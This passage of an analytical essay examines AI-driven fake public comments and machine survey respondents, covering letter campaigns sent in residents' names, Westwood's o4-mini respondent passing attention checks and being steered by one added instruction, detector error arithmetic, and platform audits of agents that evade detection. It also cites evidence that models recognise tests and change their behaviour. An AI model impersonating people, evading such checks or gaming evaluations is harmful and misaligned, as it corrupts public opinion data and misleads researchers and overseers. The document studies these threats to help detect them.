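Those three denials are good evidence that some comments used people's names without permission, but we can't tell from them how many did. Even if the five had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the unauthorised share would run from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, so genuine responses from 4% of them would have been enough for 20,000 messages. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI.

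The board rejected the fees by 7 votes to 5. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, which would have been reversed if two members of the majority had switched sides. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and the consultant behind the campaign said the opponents included almost 40 local governments. The word "swayed" in the headline is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

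A smaller case near San Francisco involved more denials. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI emailed the regional air district at least 85 letters opposing a phase-out of gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Chronicle found 10 named people who said they had not authorised the letters.

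The district's staff recommended a one-year delay, but the board voted in November 2026 to go ahead with the standards, according to Sierra Club's *Bay Area Air District moves forward with nation’s strongest water heater standards* (2026). Lawmakers had already asked California's attorney general to investigate the Southern California campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

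A model-written comment can still express a real opinion. If a resident reads a draft letter of opposition, agrees with it and sends it, a researcher is right to count her as an opponent, although the wording reveals little about her own reasons. Identical form letters are easy to recognise as one campaign, but CiviClick advertises tools for writing custom letters, and 20,000 different letters look as if 20,000 people each thought of their own arguments.

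Official counts can be wrong even without any false text. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that the US government's comment website used to ask how many people an attached file represented, and added whatever number the sender typed to the public total. In their test, one total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026. Downloading and counting the comments would have avoided this error, but not the error caused by names used without permission.

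### What 50 false accounts do to a sample

Suppose a researcher collects one post about the bus lane from each of 400 residents, and 160 of them (40%) support it. An operator's 50 false accounts then post four supportive comments each. The measured support becomes

(160 + 200) / (400 + 200) = 360/600 = 60%.

The lane now appears to have majority support. Counting each account only once reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because 210 of the 450 accounts (46.7%) still seem to be in favour. To get close to the true level of support, the researcher would have to recognise that all 50 accounts belong to one person.

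More generally, if s is the true share of support and a fraction f of the posts are false and supportive, the measured share is

s + f(1 − s).

False posts supporting a view distort its apparent popularity most when few people hold it. If a third of all posts are false and support the view, 10% support among the genuine posts looks like 40%, while 90% support looks like 93%.

The usual margin of error does not reflect the bias that false accounts introduce. For 60% of 600 posts, the 95% interval is about 56% to 64%, but the true figure is 40%. The calculation assumes 600 independent opinions, while the sample contains at most 401, those of the residents and the operator. Collecting ten times as many posts with the same share of false ones would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. An opinion poll would provide a separate check, though models can also answer online surveys.

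False accounts can distort networks even more than counts. Researchers often map who replies to whom, or who shares whose posts. If the 400 residents have six such ties each on average, their network contains 400 × 6 / 2 = 1,200 ties. If all 50 false accounts interact with one another, they add 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. Just over half of the ties are then false, although only one account in nine is. The false accounts would look like the town's most closely connected community. If they instead formed ties with residents on both sides of the argument, the town would look less divided than it is.

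*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that falsify shares and reposts. Some attackers select real users' comments, rather than generating text, and insert them where they will mislead a detection system. Checking whether a model wrote the comments would miss these attacks. Fabricated posts can also enter the data used to train rumour detectors, so they may affect the tools that researchers would use to clean a sample.

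Removing suspicious accounts can also cause errors, because genuine campaigners post in bursts and repeat each other's arguments too. Suppose a filter removes all 50 false accounts from the bus lane sample, along with 40 real supporters who belong to a local cycling group. Measured support falls to 120 of 360, or 33.3%, which is now too low.

### Estimating the share of posts that models wrote

Threat reports cannot show what share of a platform's posts come from models, because they cover only the accounts that a company caught. Researchers can instead run a detector on a sample of posts, but the result depends heavily on its errors. Let p be the true share of model-written posts, h the share of these that the detector flags, and e the share of human posts that it flags by mistake. The share of all posts that it flags is

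q = p·h + (1 − p)·e,

and solving for the true share gives

p = (q − e) / (h − e).

The detector Pangram caught 97% of the prompted imitations of famous authors but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Suppose it caught the same shares of model-written posts on social media, wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, and examined a platform where models wrote 10% of the posts. It would flag 10.6% of all posts if the operators had only prompted their models, and 1.2% if they had fine-tuned them. The second figure is barely higher than the 1% it would flag on a platform with no model-written posts, and humans would have written three-quarters of those flagged posts. Social media posts are also much shorter than literary passages, which generally makes detection harder.

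Human readers are a poor substitute for automated detectors. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people identified AI-written text with 50 to 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On an even mix of human and AI text, 52% accuracy means that readers flag AI text only 4 percentage points more often than human text (h − e = 0.04). An error of one percentage point in the flagged share would then shift the estimated share of AI text by 25 points.

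A reported share of model-written posts is hard to interpret without the detector's false positive and false negative rates, measured on similar posts and on the kinds of model that operators use. Even an exact figure would differ from the share of false opinions, because it would include posts by sincere people who asked a chatbot to tidy their grammar and leave out posts that human operators write themselves for false accounts.

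### What simulations can establish

Researchers can't ethically flood a real community with false accounts, so some build artificial networks in which models play all the users. In a study by He and colleagues, 200 simulated people based on the histories of real Reddit users discussed four topics for 50 rounds. The researchers then repeated the discussions with 80 added AI agents that always argued against the initial majority.

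| Topic | Position the AI agents argued | Simulated people holding it without the agents | With 80 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the consensus on each topic, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. Without the AI agents, 89.4% of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism and 79.5% in favour of feminism, so the majority that did not hold when the agents were added was the larger one.

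They also report that a campaign needs a critical mass of agents, because 5 or 20 among the 200 simulated people had no detectable effect. Yet in another test, a single agent among 50 simulated people raised the share against abortion from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone could see its posts. Visibility seems to have mattered more than the number of agents, and OpenAI observed the same with real accounts.

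The simulated effects sometimes outlasted the campaign. When the 80 agents left the abortion discussion after 10 rounds, opposition ended only 1 point higher than without them, but when they left after 30 rounds, it ended 5.5 points higher. He and colleagues treat the 30-round result as equivalent to keeping the agents for all 50 rounds, although opposition rose 12.5 points in their main test of the full 50 rounds. The results may therefore vary considerably between runs.

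Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, simulated an attacker who wants to divide a network. Each user has an opinion o between −1 and 1. At each step, one user writes a post, and the users connected to that person read it and update their opinions. Polarisation is the variance of opinions across all N users:

P = (1/N) Σ (o − ō)², where ō is the average opinion.

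A small number of manipulators with extreme views noticeably increased polarisation. The defences that the researchers tried reduced it, but generally not to its original level. Part of the increase arises because the polarisation measure, P, counts the manipulators as users. If 100 users have an opinion of 0 and an attacker sets five of them to 1 and five to −1, P rises from 0 to 0.1 before anyone has been persuaded. In the runs where manipulators never change their opinions, a defence can't remove that part of the increase, however well it protects everyone else.

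Simulations are more useful for testing methods, because the researcher knows exactly which accounts are false and can measure how many of them a detector misses or how far an estimate of public opinion is from the true value. Schroeder and colleagues recommend using simulations to test detectors. But the size of a simulated shift in opinion is weak evidence of how much humans would shift, because the simulated "people" are models that read whatever the program shows them. Real users skip most posts, hear about politics elsewhere and may not care about the topic. An experiment on a mock forum could measure human responses directly, if researchers randomly chose which consenting participants saw the false accounts' comments and told everyone about them afterwards.

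## Machine respondents in opinion surveys

A poll should be harder to distort than a collection of posts, because the pollster decides whom to count and each person answers only once. This protection works only if each set of answers comes from a different person. Machine respondents pass as human survey-takers and add answers that don't represent any real person's opinion. In a close poll, fewer than 20 of them can change which candidate appears to lead.

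### Why online surveys are exposed

Many online surveys are opt-in, meaning people sign up to take them, often after seeing an advert that offers a reward. Survey companies group these people into a panel and pay them a small sum for each questionnaire. Nobody watches them answer, and they can easily join under a false name.

In a hypothetical example from Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, a cheat with five accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, would earn $30,000 a month. Pew recruits its own panel by picking home addresses at random and writing to the people who live there. Each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each, so the same cheat would earn about $22 a month.

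Survey fraud is older than language models. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a November 2024 survey of 11,114 Americans that included four trap questions, to which virtually nobody could truthfully answer yes. One asked whether they had ever visited the International Space Station, and another whether they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent of respondents answered yes to at least one.

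Respondents like these mostly want to finish quickly and collect the money, but they can create striking false findings. The Bible Society reported a revival of churchgoing in Britain, especially among young people, based on a survey by the polling company YouGov. As the research organisation NatCen recounts in *No revival in sight*, YouGov later said the research was flawed because of apparently fraudulent responses, though these may not have involved language models.

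Researchers can rarely check whether an answer is true, so they check whether it makes sense. They may discard responses from people who type gibberish or ignore an instruction to choose the second option. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed such checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding. A language model can follow complicated instructions and write coherent text, so it can pass them.

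### A model that passed the checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a machine respondent with OpenAI's o4-mini to test how well these checks still work. For each questionnaire, the program randomly drew a persona with an age, gender, race, education, income, party and home state, in proportions based on census estimates. It also recorded its answers so that later ones would agree with earlier ones. A general prompt instructed the model to answer as such a person would, but gave no guidance on individual questions.

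Westwood gave the system 20 attention checks from the academic literature, such as following an instruction or recalling a passage it had just read. He ran each check with 300 personas, and the system made 10 errors in the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* overstated this result by reporting that the system "evaded detection" 99.8% of the time. Survey companies can also monitor accounts and behaviour, and in most of the tests the program only generated answers, without entering them into a survey website. Westwood demonstrated the full process separately. To prevent misuse, he withheld the scripts that submit the answers.

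The system also never claimed an impossible experience, such as having visited the moon. Removing careless or dishonest people can therefore increase the proportion of responses that come from machines. If 1,000 questionnaires include 50 from machines, and 180 human respondents fail a trap question, discarding those 180 raises the machines' share from 5% to 6.1% (50 of 820).

The answers within each questionnaire were also consistent with each other. Average monthly rent rose from $591 for personas in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 for those in the highest. Personas over 65 reported having about three children on average but spending no time at children's sporting events, because their children had grown up.

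Taken together, the personas were less believable. About 94% of those over 65 owned their homes and none of those under 30 did, although many real people under 30 are homeowners. Westwood claims only that each questionnaire looks plausible, not that the answers match the population, and did not compare them with a large human sample. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents also tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some responses look nearly universal. A researcher might notice this in a sample made up entirely of machines, but probably not if there were 20 machines among 1,600 people.

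### What one added instruction changed

Westwood then tested how easily an operator could steer the answers. He added an instruction to favour one of the two main American parties and asked the personas several political questions, including which party's candidate they would support for president in 2028.

| Added instruction | Republican candidate | Democratic candidate | Approve of President Trump |
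|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 56.3% | 34% |
| Favour the Republicans | 97.3% | 2.7% | 98% |
| Favour the Democrats | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

The share of personas who called themselves Republicans hardly changed, staying between 23.4% and 27.0%. This was to be expected, since the instruction also told the model to keep reporting its party accurately. Pollsters can correct for a sample with too few Republicans by giving each Republican's answers more weight, but this does not help when the mix of parties looks right and many of the supposed Democrats say they will vote Republican.

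The same method worked on foreign policy. Without an added instruction, 86.3% of the personas named China as America's main military rival. When Westwood told the model never to give an answer that was negative towards China, that share fell to 11.7%, and almost all the others named Russia. The system still answered correctly in English when he translated the whole prompt into Russian, Mandarin or Korean, so an operator would not need to write English.

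### The arithmetic of a contaminated poll

An operator manipulating a poll would do better to add a few false answers to many genuine ones, because nobody would believe a poll in which 97% of respondents supported one candidate.

Suppose 1,600 people answer a poll, with 808 supporting candidate A and 792 supporting candidate B. A leads by one percentage point, or 16 people. Sixteen machine respondents who choose B would produce a tie, and a seventeenth would put B ahead by 809 to 808. In general, if the leader is ahead by a fraction L of n respondents, the result reverses when the number of added answers m satisfies

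m > L × n.

Many surveys close once they have a set number of responses, so machine respondents may replace people instead of adding to the total. Replacing people makes little difference to the result. If 16 machines replace 16 randomly chosen people, A's expected lead among the remaining 1,584 people is 0.01 × 1,584 = 15.84, which is less than 16.

Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Adding 10 to 52 machine-generated responses would have reversed the lead, depending on the poll. In a poll of average size, these numbers correspond to leads of roughly half a point to three points. Generating one response cost about five cents, so 52 would cost $2.60, excluding the work of getting into the poll.

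A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people predicts very little, because the margin of error for the gap between two candidates is about 4.9 points either way. If candidate A really were one point ahead among all voters, chance alone would put candidate B ahead in about a third of such polls. Reversing such a lead is therefore less dramatic than it sounds in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), which describes the added answers as enough to have "flipped the predicted outcome".

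Westwood also estimated that 55 to 97 added answers would have put the other candidate ahead by more than the margin of error. He appears to have used the narrower margin for a single candidate's share, about 2.5 points here. In the example above, B would need about 57 machine respondents to lead by more than 2.5 points, but about 100 to lead by more than 4.9.

Deliberate contamination does more damage when several polls are averaged, because averaging removes much of the chance error but not the bias from an operator's false answers. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 people each and found that fewer than 30 false answers in each of five polls were enough to make a narrow overall lead look like a statistical tie. Thirty false answers move the lead in one poll by about two points, which wouldn't make that poll look unusual, but doing this in five polls moves the average of all ten by about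 one point.

Machine respondents could bias a poll even if nobody meant them to. With no added instruction, the personas favoured the Democratic candidate by 18 points. If candidate A is a Republican with a 16-person lead, 89 such respondents would erase it on average (89 × 0.18 ≈ 16). They would make up about 5% of the sample, and the people running them might want only the payment. The size and direction of the bias would depend on the model and the mix of personas.

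### Models that confirm a researcher's hypothesis

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly show participants different versions of a text and compare their answers. Participants may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for it by repeating five well-known experimental designs with more than 12,000 people. They told a random share of the participants the hypothesis in advance and calculated

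D = (T₁ − C₁) − (T₀ − C₀),

where T and C are the average answers in the treatment and control versions, 1 marks participants who knew the hypothesis and 0 marks those who did not. If people helped to confirm the hypothesis, D would point in the direction it predicts. On average, Mummolo and Peterson found no such effect. Even a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis did not consistently produce one.

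Inattention is one likely reason. Only 33% of participants who had received no information about the hypothesis picked the right one from a list of six or seven, and many participants missed it even after the researchers had stated it.

Westwood ran two of these experiments on his machine respondent. In one, the United States is considering a military strike on a country developing nuclear weapons, and the text describes the country as either a democracy or not. The hypothesis is that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

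| Respondents | Support a strike on a non-democracy | Support a strike on a democracy | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Mummolo and Peterson's survey | 50% | 41% | 9 |
| Westwood's machine respondent | 57% | 23% | 34 |

The model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, but the effect was almost four times as large. Its answers to a later question about the study's purpose identified the hypothesis in 85% of trials with one version of the text and 96% with the other.

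The second experiment describes a man on welfare who either was injured at work or is healthy but not motivated to get a job. Participants say whether they would restrict access to welfare. The model's answers matched the hypothesis only about 3 percentage points more often than people's did, so the exaggeration varies greatly between studies.

The large effect in the first experiment does not prove that the model shaped its answers to fit the hypothesis. Westwood asked the model to guess the hypothesis after it had answered, and a model can identify a hypothesis without having used it. The model may also have learned the results of the original, widely cited study during training. Or it may exaggerate effects, as simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models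 reproduced the direction of several effects from a human experiment, but that the size of the effects varied from model to model.

*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) gives some support to Westwood's explanation, citing evidence that advanced models can recognise when they are being tested, infer the intended task and change their behaviour. A design used by Mummolo and Peterson could help to settle the question. They told some participants that they expected an effect in one direction and told others that they expected the opposite. If a model's answers followed whichever expectation it was given, that would be hard to explain by memory of the original study or a general tendency to exaggerate.

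Whatever the cause, exaggerated answers distort an experiment differently from careless human ones. People who answer at random shrink the measured effect, so a researcher is more likely to miss something real. Machine respondents that behave like Westwood's would enlarge it. If they make up a fraction f of the sample in the strike experiment, then

measured effect = (1 − f) × 9 + f × 34.

With 10% machine respondents, an effect of 9 points becomes 11.5.

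Machine respondents could also create an effect where none exists. Suppose people don't care whether the country is a democracy, and 500 respondents read each version. The difference between the versions has to reach about 6.2 points to be statistically significant. If the machines again show a difference of 34 points, they would produce 6.2 points on average if they made up about 18% of the sample. With 5,000 respondents for each version, a difference of 2 points would be significant, and machines would need to make up only about 6% of the sample. It therefore takes more contamination to distort the result of an experiment than that of a close poll, where 1% may reverse the lead. But recruiting more respondents from the same contaminated panel makes a false finding more likely.

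Checking whether simulated data look realistic would not reliably show whether they reproduce an experiment's effects accurately. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li (2026) had three models simulate an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled human ones was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced the experiment's effects.

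### Getting into the sample

The calculation with 17 added answers assumes that an operator can get 17 machine respondents into a particular poll. Westwood concedes that this requires accounts on the right panel, and that the survey company must then select those accounts. Suppose a panel has 100,000 members and the company draws its 1,600 respondents from them at random. An operator would expect to place

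accounts × 1,600 / 100,000

machine respondents in the poll, and would need about 1,063 accounts to place 17. The company might notice so many accounts, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is far easier than going undetected in a managed panel over time.

Westwood did not measure how many machine respondents there are. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) examined seven platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. The share of respondents who failed at least one test for AI ranged from 6% to 41% across the platforms, although some of those who failed may have been people.

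The risk also depends on how a survey finds its respondents. Westwood considers it greatest in river sampling, where a company recruits people as they browse the web and sends them straight to a survey, so an operator doesn't have to wait for the company to select accounts from a panel. He thinks surveys that choose home addresses or telephone numbers at random are probably immune, because nobody can volunteer for them. Someone invited by post could still paste the questions into a chatbot, but that would corrupt only one set of answers.

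## How common machine answers are, and how survey platforms check for them

Westwood showed in 2025 that a model can pass as a survey respondent, but not how many respondents are models. Published estimates range from under 1% to over 80%. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers have counted different behaviours, on platforms that recruit people in very different ways.

### Helpers, agents with a link, and agents in a panel

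Rothschild and colleagues distinguish three cases that they think the debate has confused. In the first, a person takes the survey but gets help from a model, typically with open-ended questions, which ask for an answer in the respondent's own words. In the second, a person sends the survey's link to an agent, a model that can operate a web browser, and the agent answers every question. In the third, an agent has its own account on a survey panel and completes one survey after another without any human involvement.

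Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph may still hold the opinion in it, and probably answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. An AI agent can fill in a whole questionnaire with answers that reflect nobody's opinion, but somebody has to give it the link to each survey. An agent enrolled in a survey panel doesn't need someone to supply each link, so one operator could run many of them. However, each agent has to build a believable account and get past the panel company's monitoring for months, so Rothschild and colleagues want separate evidence that this happens.

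A panel member with a genuine passport might use an AI agent to answer every survey, and the company's identity checks would not detect this.

### How often people get help from a model

The best-known figure comes from Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*. They surveyed participants on Prolific, and 34% reported having used a model to help with open-ended questions. This is the share of people who had ever done so, not the share of answers that a model wrote. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, adds that there were about 800 participants, of whom about a quarter used models sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently. Suppose the occasional users (25%) get help in one survey out of five, and the frequent users (9%) in four out of five. The share of surveys with some help is then

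0.25 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.8 ≈ 12%.

A higher figure, 45%, comes from a pilot study on Prolific by Anne-Marie Nussberger's team at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The preprint, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, reported that "up to 45%" of submissions evidently involved a model. The published version, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, specifies that 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, and that many of their answers seemed to be model-written. One answer included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Participants who copied the question into a translation program would also have been counted, so 45% is an upper limit.

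Recording keystrokes is a narrower measure that lets researchers check whether a participant could have typed the submitted answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used this method on 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. Despite measures to deter it, about 9% submitted text that they could not have typed themselves and might have copied from a model or another source. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others but answered questionnaire scales less consistently. Simulations suggested that this much undetected cheating could shrink a measured effect by 10%. Detecting the smaller effect would require about 1/0.9² ≈ 1.23 times as many people, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect size. The study puts the increase at up to 30%.

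The share of machine answers depends heavily on the survey platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs, and suspected that a model had helped with under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They had no independent way to confirm their suspicions, and found no AI agents on either platform.

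All their participants had approval ratings above 98%, meaning researchers had accepted nearly all of their earlier work. The results on Mechanical Turk suggest that such a rating is a poor guide to who writes the answers. A likely reason, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), is that researchers routinely approve assisted submissions.

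### How often an agent takes the survey

AI agents appear to be much rarer than people who get help from AI. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint led by Prolific researcher Andrew Gordon, recruited 5,200 respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported in April 2026 that a detector used in the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The preprint lists 13 recruitment conditions on 10 platforms, so the "12 companies" are probably 12 of those conditions. It gives a range of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk.

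The main detector looked for an automated browser, so it would not have flagged a person who pasted in a paragraph from ChatGPT. This largely explains why Gordon's team found almost no agents on platforms where other researchers found many model-assisted answers. The preprint also reports signs that people used models on open-ended or difficult questions.

Even the flagged responses on Mechanical Turk may not have come from language models. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the three chatbots the team tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon attributes the flagged responses to the simple scripted bots that have been a problem in online surveys for decades.

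For an audit of seven platforms published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues chose their own tests instead of relying on a platform's detector. They tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents and hardly any people. The most effective checked for unnaturally fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting. Another, known as a reverse shibboleth, asked questions that models can answer and most people can't. Two hid instructions in transparent text that only an agent would read, and the fifth was reCAPTCHA, a Google tool that scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks.

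| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

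The audit's figures are too weak to support the claim, made in a commentary published with it, that bots have significantly penetrated all major platforms (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*). Prolific's rate of 6.0% does not differ significantly from the 2.4% among people tested in person. The in-person rate probably understates how often genuine online participants fail the tests, because unsupervised people can also fail by looking up answers or pasting text. The higher rates on other platforms are stronger evidence of bots, but they count suspicious responses, not confirmed agents. Mechanical Turk, which had the worst problem, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

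Respondents who failed the tests also rated the use of AI in surveys as more ethical than the others did, with an average of 2.47 against 1.04. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that agents can distort a survey's results. But people who paste answers from a chatbot would presumably also approve of doing so, so the gap could have arisen without any agents.

### What a perfect test score leaves open

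The figure of less than 1% depends on Prolific's detector, which correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by agents and all 124 completed by people in a trial. A perfect score on so few surveys still leaves room for error. If the detector wrongly flags a share e of people, the probability that it flags none of 124 is

(1 − e)¹²⁴,

which falls to 5% when e is about 2.4%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after zero errors in n trials, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, here 3/124 ≈ 2.4%.

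The trial can't rule out a false-alarm rate of just under 1%, which would be enough to produce every flag outside Mechanical Turk even if no agents were present. The flagged share there shouldn't be read as a precise count of agents. The 16% flagged on Mechanical Turk is far too high to be explained by false alarms at the rates the trial allows.

The detector could also miss agents. The 125 surveys came from five agents that each took the survey 25 times (Gordon 2026, *Authenticity checks*). Four were commercial products, and Prolific's engineers built the fifth to avoid detection. Repeated runs of one agent show little about agents with a different design. Even if these five were a random sample of all the designs in use, as many as 45% of designs could still escape detection (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45). If the detector caught only half of the agents in real surveys, a flagged share of 1% could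 mean that 2% of respondents were agents.

The trial used Prolific members with the highest approval ratings, so false alarms may be more common among newcomers or people with unusual browser software.

Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, funded the comparison of platforms. Two of the preprint's authors work there and a third used to advise it, although the academic co-authors told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate. He points to Prolific's financial stake and objects that outside researchers can't verify the claims because they have no access to the detector. Customers can use the detector in their own studies, and Prolific credits them double the price of every response it flags. This gives the company a reason to avoid false alarms, but customers get nothing for an agent the detector misses.

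### The dispute over evidence

In early 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that unusual reaction-time patterns in one of their own data sets might mean bots had already entered Prolific. Chetverikov's *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) compared the data with results collected offline from a similar task and concluded that the concerns were unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that the patterns could not show that bots were present. But they also published videos of bots, built just by prompting a model, performing three typical online experiments.

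Westwood and Samuel Frederick had meanwhile answered the original letter with an audit that used typing speed and pasting to check one platform, and called contamination "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues replied that the audit's rate was probably inflated, because there was no sign that it had first applied the usual measures against AI-assisted answers. They also complained that the audit omitted the questionnaire, sampling procedure and analysis, so readers couldn't tell whether it had measured AI agents, people using AI or an artefact of the method.

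The survey platforms' strongest argument is that getting past the checks in one survey is far easier than going undetected in a panel over time. Prolific and CloudResearch track each account's devices and behaviour across many surveys and look for groups of accounts that act alike. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, compares the difference to taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon also objects to the lack of a human comparison and notes that Westwood's program correctly named nearly 75% of American state capitals, which he considers suspiciously high.

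Westwood's side has a strong reply: a detector counts only the agents it catches. A low count could mean that there are few agents or that the good ones go undetected. His program was designed to imitate human mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. The companies that call the danger exaggerated also sell the samples in question.

Both sides use methods that readers can't fully inspect and have to take on trust. CloudResearch keeps its detection methods secret for much the same reason that Westwood withheld his scripts, to avoid helping fraudsters. PNAS, which published Westwood's work, rejected the reply by Rothschild and colleagues in May 2026. Rothschild and colleagues disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another once advised it.

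The October 2026 audit offers the best independent evidence on this point. Zhang and colleagues extended Westwood's prompt and gave it to commercial agents, and their tests caught every agent that worked alone. With occasional human help, ChatGPT Atlas evaded detection in a third of runs. The tests always caught the six agents built by outside experts who had not seen them. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, although the designer did not try to evade reCAPTCHA. Keeping tests secret therefore seems to make them harder to evade, but it also prevents others from checking them.

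The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, against about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby find this only mildly reassuring because agents keep getting cheaper, and the fraud would become profitable if the cost halved three times. The cost also deters only people who want the money. Seventeen answers, enough to reverse a one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people, would cost an operator about $106, though the operator would also have to get accounts into the sample.

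Rothschild and colleagues call for research on whether agents can keep accounts in real panels, go unnoticed and still be numerous enough to affect results. A panel company could test this by letting outside researchers enrol a known number of agents and counting how many remain. The most direct claim so far that agents are present in panels comes from a company, CloudResearch. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports that it has detected fully autonomous agents in less than 0.1% of its traffic. Most were crude, but a handful were sophisticated and costly. If that share applied to the roughly 400 million surveys the company says it screens each year, there could still be up to 400,000 attempts annually.

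### Careless and dishonest people

Many of those who play down the problem of agents worry more about poor answers from humans. In Gordon's comparison, the difference in the quality of human answers between types of platform was several times larger than any effect of agents or assisted answers. Companies that recruit and manage their own participants did best, and marketplaces that resell respondents from many suppliers did worst. Bradley (2026), in *The AI agent debate in online research*, puts the cost of one respondent who passes a strict quality threshold at $8.26 on platforms that manage their own participants and $74.43 on marketplaces. Bradley is the chief executive of Prolific, which belongs to the cheaper group.

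Many apparent bots have turned out to be people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how Litman's team investigated Mechanical Turk respondents with a history of bad data. The surveys were meant for Americans, but when shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% of these respondents used the Indian English name (brinjal) instead of the American one. The team then interviewed suspected respondents by video and found real people, many with little English, who wanted the payment. It also found people buying and selling worker accounts on Facebook.

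CloudResearch, which sells protection against survey fraud, estimates in *The Bot Olympics* that 30–40% of online survey responses are fraudulent or unusable. It cites an online survey in which 20% of young Americans appeared to believe that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew Research Center found 3% with a better sample. Litman's studies date from 2018 to 2023, before agents that could take a survey were widely available, so they can't show how many respondents are agents now. Still, Westwood agrees that people rushing through surveys for money are probably the most common problem.

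A rare problem can do more harm than a common one. Suppose candidate A leads a poll by one point. If 10% of respondents are careless people who choose at random, the lead shrinks to 0.9 points on average. If 1% are agents told to choose candidate B, the lead disappears. The two threats could also merge, since a fraudster with poor English could use an agent to write fluent answers.

### Identity checks and account history

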